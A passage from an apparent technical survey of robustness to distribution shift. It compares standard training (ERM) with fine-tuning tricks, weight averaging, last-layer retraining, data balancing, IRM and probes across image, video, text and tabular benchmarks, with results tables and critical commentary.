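The remedy is to find a good final layer by linear probing, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the final weight would start at 2, so the errors would be zero and the feature would not change. When the pretrained features are imperfect, some errors remain and fine-tuning can correct them, usually with much smaller changes to the representation. The proof covers only perfect features, so the evidence that the remedy works in practice comes from experiments.

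Kumar and colleagues tested it on ten shifts, using CLIP or self-supervised networks. They chose all settings on data from the original distribution.

| Average accuracy (%) | Original distribution | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing under only two of the ten shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose test sets closely imitate the original data. The two-step method beat full fine-tuning under all ten and took about the same amount of computation.

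A third of linear probing's lead over full fine-tuning comes from DomainNet. Networks trained on its sketches and tested on other styles scored 79.7% with linear probing and 55.5% with full fine-tuning. The shift does not explain the whole gap, because full fine-tuning also scored lower on sketches, with 84.5% against 89.4% for linear probing. This is perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. Over the other nine test sets, linear probing led by an average of 5 points.

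Further tests mostly support the proposed mechanism. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning scored 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On a dataset of 17 animal categories, full fine-tuning moved the features about 20 times as far as the two-step method did. It also moved them further for images from the original distribution than for shifted ones, as the theory predicts, but only by 13%. The two kinds of image probably share many directions, unlike the inputs in the example.

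The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features. With an older self-supervised network, full fine-tuning scored 71% under the animal shift, while linear probing scored 66%. Full fine-tuning may therefore be better for data that pretraining covered poorly.

### Averaging weights

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss stops falling and the point where it has clearly started to rise. Older versions of weight averaging saved the weights only once every few passes through the data, which gives too few sets of weights on DomainNet, where training lasts less than two passes.

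The idea is to find a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Cha and colleagues measure this with the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma} \hat{\mathcal E}(\theta + \Delta)$$

A distribution shift changes the loss at every setting of the weights. If the training loss is low throughout a wide region, the loss on a new domain is more likely to be low near the centre of that region than near its edge. In their plots, ordinary training stopped near the edge of such a region, while the averaged weights lay near the centre.

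They also prove that error on a new domain is at most the sum of this worst-case loss, the distance between the domains, and a sampling term that grows with the number of weights. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and the 10,000 images of PACS, and for any small $\gamma$, the sampling term far exceeds the largest possible loss. The theorem is a reason to look for flat regions, but it guarantees nothing about networks of this size.

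SWAD's largest gain over DomainBed's published ERM scores was on DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.5%. In the same study, Mixup and CutMix, which often improve accuracy on the training domains, were not effective on new ones.

A second kind of averaging, WiSE-FT, uses the pretrained model itself. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduces it as a way to combine the robustness of a zero-shot model with the accuracy of a fine-tuned one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the developer averages the two sets of weights:

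$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If fine-tuning changed only the final layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs. If it changed the whole network, accuracy in practice stays high for every weighted average of the two, although averaging could in principle produce a model whose outputs are nonsense.

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, as CLIP can. For networks without this ability, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear probe with a model fine-tuned from that probe. It uses $\alpha = 0.5$ by default, which avoids having to choose $\alpha$ without test-domain data. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, averaging early and late versions of a model during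 fine-tuning to keep the early version's varied answers and the late version's accuracy.

### Penalising changes to the features

*Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022) proposes MIRO, which adds a penalty to the training loss to preserve pretrained features. Ideally, the penalty would maintain high mutual information between the network's features and those of an oracle model, whose representation would suit every domain. No such model exists, so MIRO uses the pretrained model instead. This works better the closer the pretrained model is to an oracle, and the gains were indeed larger with CLIP than with weaker networks. When Son and colleagues removed much of CLIP's knowledge of drawings, MIRO did far worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

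Linear probing before fine-tuning and SWAD still count as simple baselines. Both minimise the ordinary average loss, need no domain labels and could appeal to a developer who expects no shift. WiSE-FT is a borderline case because it adds almost no computation, but its main purpose is to recover robustness that fine-tuning has lost. MIRO also needs no domain labels, but it is a specialised method because it changes the objective and adds a penalty to tune.

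### Newer methods for CLIP and DINO

Recent methods for CLIP often train its prompts, the text that accompanies each class name. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate prompt for each training domain, then fine-tunes the image encoder together with a small module that weights the prompts for each image. The method, GuiDG, needs domain labels and works on top of other fine-tuning methods.

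The ERM baseline in Li and colleagues' comparison includes WiSE-FT, so it is stronger than plain fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains for the same CLIP vision transformer. The first three rows are published scores, and the rest come from their own runs.

| Accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 96.2 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 33.8 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
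| MIRO | 95.6 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 75.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 97.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| ERM with WiSE-FT | 96.7 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 51.0 | 60.2 | 75.3 |
| ERM with WiSE-FT and GuiDG | 97.6 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 76.3 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 78.3 |
| CLIPood with GuiDG | 97.3 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 78.7 |

ERM with weight averaging beat zero-shot CLIP by 5 points, whereas plain fine-tuning had done worse than zero-shot CLIP in Teterwak and colleagues' results. More than half of the improvement comes from Terra Incognita, where zero-shot CLIP is weak.

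GuiDG added 1.0 point to ERM, but the two WiSE-FT rows differ by 1.1 points despite using essentially the same recipe, so implementation details affect the result as much as the new method does. GuiDG helped more when labels were scarce. With 8 labelled images per class, it added about 2.5 points on both Office-Home and DomainNet, but with 16 it added less than half a point. CLIPood's lead over ERM is larger, at 3 points, though much of it comes from a 9-point lead on Terra Incognita.

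Sometimes no fine-tuning is necessary. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Yilun Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers by ERM on frozen features from CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They compared ordinary pooled ERM with a domain-informed version that also receives a short description of the image's style, such as "a pencil sketch", encoded by a language model.

| Accuracy on unseen PACS domains (%) | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
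|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 |

Pooled ERM on the large CLIP network matched the best published result that Zhu and colleagues cite, 98.6% for the prompt-based method PromptStyler. The style description helped the small networks more than the large ones. Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts this. One classifier can be right for every style in PACS, so knowing the style helps only if the classifier is too limited to find that solution.

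However, this experiment limits what the description can do. In a linear classifier, the description can only add a constant to each class's score for all images of a given style, so it cannot change how the classifier uses the image features. PACS is also an easy test for CLIP, which already scores about 96% on it zero-shot.

### Retraining the final layer

Preserving pretrained features does little about a spurious correlation, because even a linear probe learns the correlation from the biased data.

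Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined what such a network learns about the birds. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s with ERM on three versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
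|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was fine-tuned without any images of birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the first network did. It had the features it needed but gave the background too much weight.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the training data with ordinary ERM.
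2. Take a held-out set with group labels, keep every example of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
3. Fit a new final layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws and average the final layers.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Once the features are stored, retraining takes minutes on one processor, even with more than a million images.

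### Balancing the data

Another option is to balance the data before training the whole network. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM and GroupDRO with several ways of doing this. One is group subsampling, which deletes majority examples and which Sagawa and colleagues had tried on CelebA. Another is class reweighting, which samples the rarer class more often and needs no group labels in training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset and ran each five times.

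The next table combines the two studies. All the networks are pretrained ResNet-50s or BERT models.

| Study and method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko: ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Kirichenko: last-layer retraining | validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Kirichenko: GroupDRO | training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
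| Idrissi: ERM | validation set, for tuning | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Idrissi: class reweighting | validation set, for tuning | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Idrissi: group subsampling | training and validation sets | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Idrissi: GroupDRO | training and validation sets | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched GroupDRO on every benchmark except MultiNLI, and it did not need group labels for the training set. However, it lowered average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. It also trains on validation examples that most other methods use only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has such examples should train on them.

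Group subsampling averaged 78.8% over the four datasets and GroupDRO 80.5%. GroupDRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, since subsampling was 0.9 points ahead on average over the other three. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each group. A network trained from scratch could hardly learn to recognise birds from so few, so pretraining probably makes it possible to discard the rest.

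Discarding data can help for reasons unrelated to memorisation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses maximum-margin classifiers, whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. It proves that discarding data to balance the groups can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. A larger group is likely to contain more extreme examples, which have more influence on the boundary.

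ERM's score on CelebA is 46.9% in one study and 79.7% in the other. The main reason is probably that Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy, ERM's four-dataset average fell by 15.6 points and GroupDRO's by 14.9. Replacing ERM with GroupDRO gained only 7 points, so group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training it. An ERM score therefore means little unless the study reports how it chose the model.

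### Is the representation or the final layer at fault?

On the standard benchmarks, ERM's weakness seems to lie mainly in the final layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found that GroupDRO's lead over ERM nearly disappears once both have a retrained final layer. Retraining did not improve the best GroupDRO models, so their final layers were already close to optimal. Early stopping also made little difference to the representation. Networks may give more weight to the spurious feature late in training, but they keep the information about the core feature.

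A model trained with ERM may have learned the core feature during pretraining rather than from the task data. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a final layer to balanced Waterbirds images. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy without fine-tuning its features, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. For a large ConvNeXt, whose pretraining data include many of the same kinds of bird, fine-tuning raised the score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, though it came much closer on CelebA.

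Waterbirds therefore mostly tests what a network learned in pretraining. On the other datasets, fine-tuning improved the features of every network tested, but the training procedure could still damage them. On the satellite images, adding mixup lowered worst-group accuracy after retraining from 42% without augmentation to 30%.

A new final layer is not always enough. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% on the worst group. A new final layer recovered high accuracy if the harder object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. The networks had apparently not learned the vehicle features well enough.

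When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21% of the time. Retraining only the final layer on images without natural textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

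A formula from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, shows how the two causes combine. In a simplified setting, the error on the worst group is typically

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac12\, r_{\text{spurious}}\, S - \tfrac12\, r_{\text{core}}\, C\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $C$ is the distance between the average features of different classes on the same background, and $S$ is the distance between the average features of the same class on different backgrounds. Both depend on the representation. The correlations $r$ measure how closely the final layer's weights align with each of these differences.

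Suppose $C = 3$ and $S = 2$, and the final layer has a correlation of 0.6 with the core direction and 0.8 with the spurious one. The worst-group error is then 46%. If the two directions are perpendicular, the best final layer has a correlation of 1 with the core direction and 0 with the spurious one, and the error falls to 7%. But if the representation separates the classes poorly, with $C = 1$, even that final layer has an error of 31%. Retraining can correct how the classifier weights the features, but it can't reduce the error below the limit set by the representation.

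Park and colleagues add the two terms to the worst-group loss as penalties. Their method, SCER, requires group labels for all the training data. The comparison below includes PDE, which starts training on a small set and gradually adds data, and ElRep, which penalises the size of the final features.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | GroupDRO | PDE | ElRep | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 90.3 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
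| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 72.1 | 86.7 |

SCER is the most consistent of these methods, but progress since 2022 is modest. GroupDRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is well below its scores in the two earlier studies, 87.1% and 91.4%. Last-layer retraining had already reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with an ERM representation and fewer group labels. The gain on CelebA, from 88.3% to 91.4%, is clearer, although the two scores come from different experiments.

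The learning rate may also explain part of the gap between ERM and specialised methods. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher learning rates made networks rely more on core features, across many datasets, architectures and optimisers. They link this to confident mistakes these networks make on minority examples during training. Such mistakes produce a large loss, which gives these examples more influence on the weights.

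This advice conflicts with the need to preserve pretrained features, since Hwang and colleagues found that a low learning rate helped limit the damage from fine-tuning. A developer may therefore want a low rate when expecting new kinds of input and a high rate when worried about a spurious correlation. Validation accuracy on the original distribution may not show which rate works better under the shift.

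## Does the pattern hold outside image classification?

The pattern mostly holds outside image classification. With video, sound and text, standard training (ERM) usually comes close to specialised methods when both start from pretrained networks. On tabular data, ERM does well without pretraining. The two clear exceptions are motor fault detection, where the best specialised method beat ERM by 8 points, and text with a shortcut that reverses at test time, where IRM beat ERM by up to 58 points.

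### Video, sound and vibration

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* does for combined signals, such as video with sound, what DomainBed did for images. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares nine methods (ERM and eight specialised ones) on six datasets, and the researchers trained 7,402 networks to do so. There are four kinds of shift:

- recognising actions such as cutting and pouring in a new kitchen (EPIC-Kitchens)
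- recognising actions such as sleeping and swimming when the performers change between humans, animals and cartoon characters (HAC)
- diagnosing faults in an electric motor from its vibration and sound, at a speed absent from training (HUST Motor)
- judging whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative, using two English video collections and one Chinese one

Most of the specialised methods try to stop one signal from dominating the others. The researchers tried each method with its default settings and 10 random combinations of settings, then chose among these by validation on the training domains. The next table shows average accuracy on unseen domains. The first two rows use video and sound, and the last column comes from models trained on the test domain itself.

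| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Average of eight specialised methods | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 59.8 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The paper calls the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment, where half of the specialised methods did worse than ERM, and for HAC, where the best method's lead is about as large as the variation between training runs. It is harder to accept for the other two rows, where seven of the eight specialised methods beat ERM. In the kitchens, the best method closed 45% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the test kitchen, and it led by at least 4 points with every combination of video, sound and optical flow. On the motors, the best method beat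 ERM by 7 to 9 points at all four test speeds and made 28% fewer errors.

A developer would not know in advance which method would be best. MBCD ranked first on the kitchen data but last on the motor data, where it was slightly worse than ERM. MOOSA was more consistent, beating ERM in all four rows by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. It trains the network on extra tasks built from the training data, such as predicting one signal from another and reassembling shuffled pieces. These tasks resemble self-supervised pretraining, so they may partly make up for its absence.

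Only the motor network, a small convolutional network with four layers, seems to have had no pretraining. The video and sound networks were pretrained on large collections of clips, and the sentiment models used features from BERT. The large gap on the motor data therefore fits the idea that pretraining leaves less for specialised methods to correct. But pretraining may not explain the gap, because the motor task also differs in its signals, its kind of shift and its room for improvement. A proper test would train the kitchen networks from random weights, or pretrain the motor network on recordings of other machines.

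The closest test to this replaced the video and sound networks with pretrained transformers, for ERM and four of the specialised methods. The best method's lead over ERM fell from 5.1 points to 0.7 in the kitchens and from 2.0 to 1.5 on HAC. In the kitchens, the lead shrank because the specialised methods lost more accuracy than ERM, not because ERM improved. All five methods became less accurate with the transformers there, with ERM losing 3.8 points and MBCD losing 8.2. On HAC, ERM gained 5.8 points with the transformers, but the lead changed little.

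Zero-shot models show the same divide as they do for images. The largest CLIP model scored 91.1% on HAC, close to the 92.8% of a model trained on the test domain, but only 33.0% on the kitchen videos. The best zero-shot model on those videos, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 39.7%, about 20 points below ERM. Cartoons and animals are common on the web, while first-person video of everyday cooking is probably much rarer.

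A simple augmentation also made ERM more accurate when one signal was missing. On HAC, randomly hiding either the video or the sound during training raised accuracy from 28.5% to 32.7% with sound alone and from 67.1% to 68.2% with video alone. Accuracy with both signals stayed the same.

More varied training data helped more than any change of method. ERM improved by 8.5 points when trained on two kitchens instead of one, and by 27.3 points when trained on three motor speeds instead of one. The extra domains also enlarged the training sets, which may explain part of these gains.

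### Ordinary shifts in text

For text, the broadest comparison is *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark called BOSS. It covers five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence implies another, finding names, and answering questions from a passage. Each task has one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources.

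Yuan and colleagues argued that many earlier tests contained hardly any shift. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, so switching to film reviews did not lower its score. The same model scored 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on a dataset that includes sentences written to fool sentiment classifiers. For their benchmark, BOSS, they preferred test sets that differed in meaning from the training data and caused large drops in score.

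Even on these harder tests, five robustness methods did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning, although some helped slightly in particular cases. All the methods started from pretrained language models, so, as with DomainBed, the result does not show how much pretraining contributed.

Accuracy under shift usually rose linearly with accuracy on the original distribution, as it does for many image datasets. One exception was ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. As models improved on MNLI, their accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose. The models may have learned a shortcut first and the rare counterexamples later, as on HANS.

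Yuan and colleagues also tested large language models, including GPT-3.5. With enough training data, smaller fine-tuned models did better on the original distribution. Under shift, large models using in-context learning did better, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no change to the weights. This agrees with the results for zero-shot image models on biased data. However, the comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the researchers had picked test sets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. Language models have also improved so much since 2023 that the size of the difference is out of date.

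### Text with a shortcut that reverses

Specialised methods can do far better than ERM on text when the training data contain a strong shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compared ERM with IRM on three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling romances from thrillers by their plot descriptions. Both methods trained only a linear layer on frozen features from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, so they differed only in their objective.

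The researchers created a shortcut in three ways:

- *From the label.* They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text, and the choice of word usually matched the label.
- *From a common cause.* A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- *From selection.* They left the texts unchanged but chose which ones to keep, so that, for example, most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones.

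The shortcut varied in strength between two training environments, as IRM requires. With the first and third kinds, it agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the shortcut always indicated the wrong label.

| Accuracy with the shortcut reversed (%) | Book reviews, ERM | Book reviews, IRM | News, ERM | News, IRM | Film genres, ERM | Film genres, IRM |
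|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the label | 11.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| From a common cause | 50.1 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| From selection | 54.4 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM outperformed ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Both methods used the same frozen features, so ERM failed because of how it weighted them, as it did with the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

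On the original distribution, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM, so a developer who chose between them by ordinary validation would pick ERM, just as on Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the strength of IRM's penalty using accuracy on the reversed data, which a developer would not normally have. When the shortcut came from the label or from selection, IRM beat ERM with nearly every penalty strength they tried, so the choice of strength mattered little.

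The results for a common cause are less certain. In the search for a good penalty, ERM beat IRM on all three datasets, at every penalty and level of label noise. Yet the paper describes IRM as consistently better and does not explain why the search and the main results disagree.

ERM's failure also depended partly on wrong labels. In the experiments where the shortcut was based on the label, the researchers randomly changed 20% of the training labels before inserting the words. This limits how well a text's content can predict its label, which makes the inserted word relatively more useful. In the penalty search on the news dataset, ERM scored 41.0% and IRM 80.2% with the changed labels. With clean labels and the same IRM penalty, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3%. On the other two datasets, IRM stayed ahead even with clean labels.

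IRM also did well on a bias that already existed in the data. The researchers trained classifiers on biographies to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, such as physician and nurse. They sampled the training data so that a person's gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. They also changed a quarter of the training labels. On test biographies of people whose gender was unusual for their profession, such as male nurses and female physicians, ERM averaged 43.4% over ten pairs of professions and IRM 78.8%. ERM did worst when the two professions were similar, probably because the rest of the biography was less informative in those cases.

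The gain almost disappeared in a film-sentiment task with a rarer shortcut. Five percent of the training reviews contained an actor's name that usually matched the label, Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |
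| All test reviews together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

With a strong penalty, IRM relied much less on the names, but it lost more accuracy elsewhere than it gained on the misleading reviews. A weak penalty gave 74.5% accuracy overall, only 0.6 points above ERM, and left most of the reliance on names in place. Whether IRM is worth using here depends on how common misleading names will be in practice.

In these experiments, unlike most real uses of IRM, the researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments to expose it. In an earlier test on MNLI, which Grunenwald and colleagues cite, IRM helped little when the dataset's natural genres served as environments, and more when the environments were designed to differ in a known bias. This helps reconcile their results with those on BOSS and WILDS, where the training data rarely come divided in a way that exposes the shortcut.

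### Classifiers on a language model's activations

Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a pretrained language model computes internally as it processes a text. They use probes to check, for example, whether a model represents a statement as true. The standard probe is logistic regression, which is ERM on frozen features.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Many latents seem to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as living rooms. One might expect a probe built on a few of these latents to need fewer labels and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one built on the activations themselves.

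In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the sparse autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

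The researchers mainly tested whether a developer who already has the ordinary classifiers would gain from adding the sparse-autoencoder probes and choosing among them all by validation. With plenty of clean, balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also did not help on average when labels were few or classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong, validation data would also be unreliable, so the researchers compared a single sparse-autoencoder probe with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

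To test distribution shift, one study trained probes on eight datasets and tested each on 300 altered examples. Three tests translated the text into another language, three changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tasks. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better overall than the sparse-autoencoder probe.

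In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was not spurious, since it did detect living rooms in English. Removing latents that another language model classified as irrelevant raised the AUC by only 0.02 on this task and 0.05 on another, so spurious latents explain little of the loss.

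*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from earlier work. Researchers had used chat conversations to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage, much as unequal tuning did in domain generalisation. Their probes normally use only the activations at the last word or word fragment of a text. When they let only the sparse-autoencoder probes use the whole text, the share of datasets on which those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the baselines use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

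### Tables of data

Tabular data, such as records of loan applicants or patients, allows a different kind of check because pretraining has been rare for it. Earlier work on distribution shift also paid it little attention. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a benchmark to fill this gap, noting that developers use such data for important tasks like credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

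Pretrained models for tables now exist. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. It takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. On small datasets, it has beaten methods based on decision trees, which had long been the strongest choice.

The older methods performed better under distribution shift in an early test. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used nine datasets from TableShift and a similar benchmark, WhyShift. The best model was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors left by the earlier ones. It beat TabPFN when the relation between inputs and labels changed and, by a smaller margin, when only the inputs changed.

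XGBoost minimises the training loss plus a penalty on complicated trees, so it is a regularised form of ERM. Its result shows that ERM can be a strong baseline under shift without pretraining, at least on tabular data. The comparison was with a pretrained model, so it does not show whether ERM matches specialised methods such as GroupDRO or IRM on such data.

Pretraining would plausibly help less with tables than with images. CLIP handles sketches largely because its training data included many of them, but pretraining on artificial tables gives a model no facts about borrowers or patients. And if the relation between income and loan defaults changes after a recession, a model can't learn the new relation from earlier data. Pretraining could still help a model handle unfamiliar inputs when the relation stays the same, which would fit the smaller gap in that case.

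Evidence on newer models is still limited. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the robustness of tabular foundation models to shift as underexplored, and covers only three TableShift datasets, on credit, childhood lead exposure and voting.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies how to detect harmful shifts for two recent pretrained tabular models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, on 14 datasets. Seven are ordinary tables, and the other seven contain images or text, including Waterbirds, PACS and the tumour slides. A pretrained network such as DINOv2 first turns the images or text into columns of features. The shift's effect on accuracy ranged from catastrophic to harmless across the datasets, so a developer cannot assume that such a model will withstand a shift.
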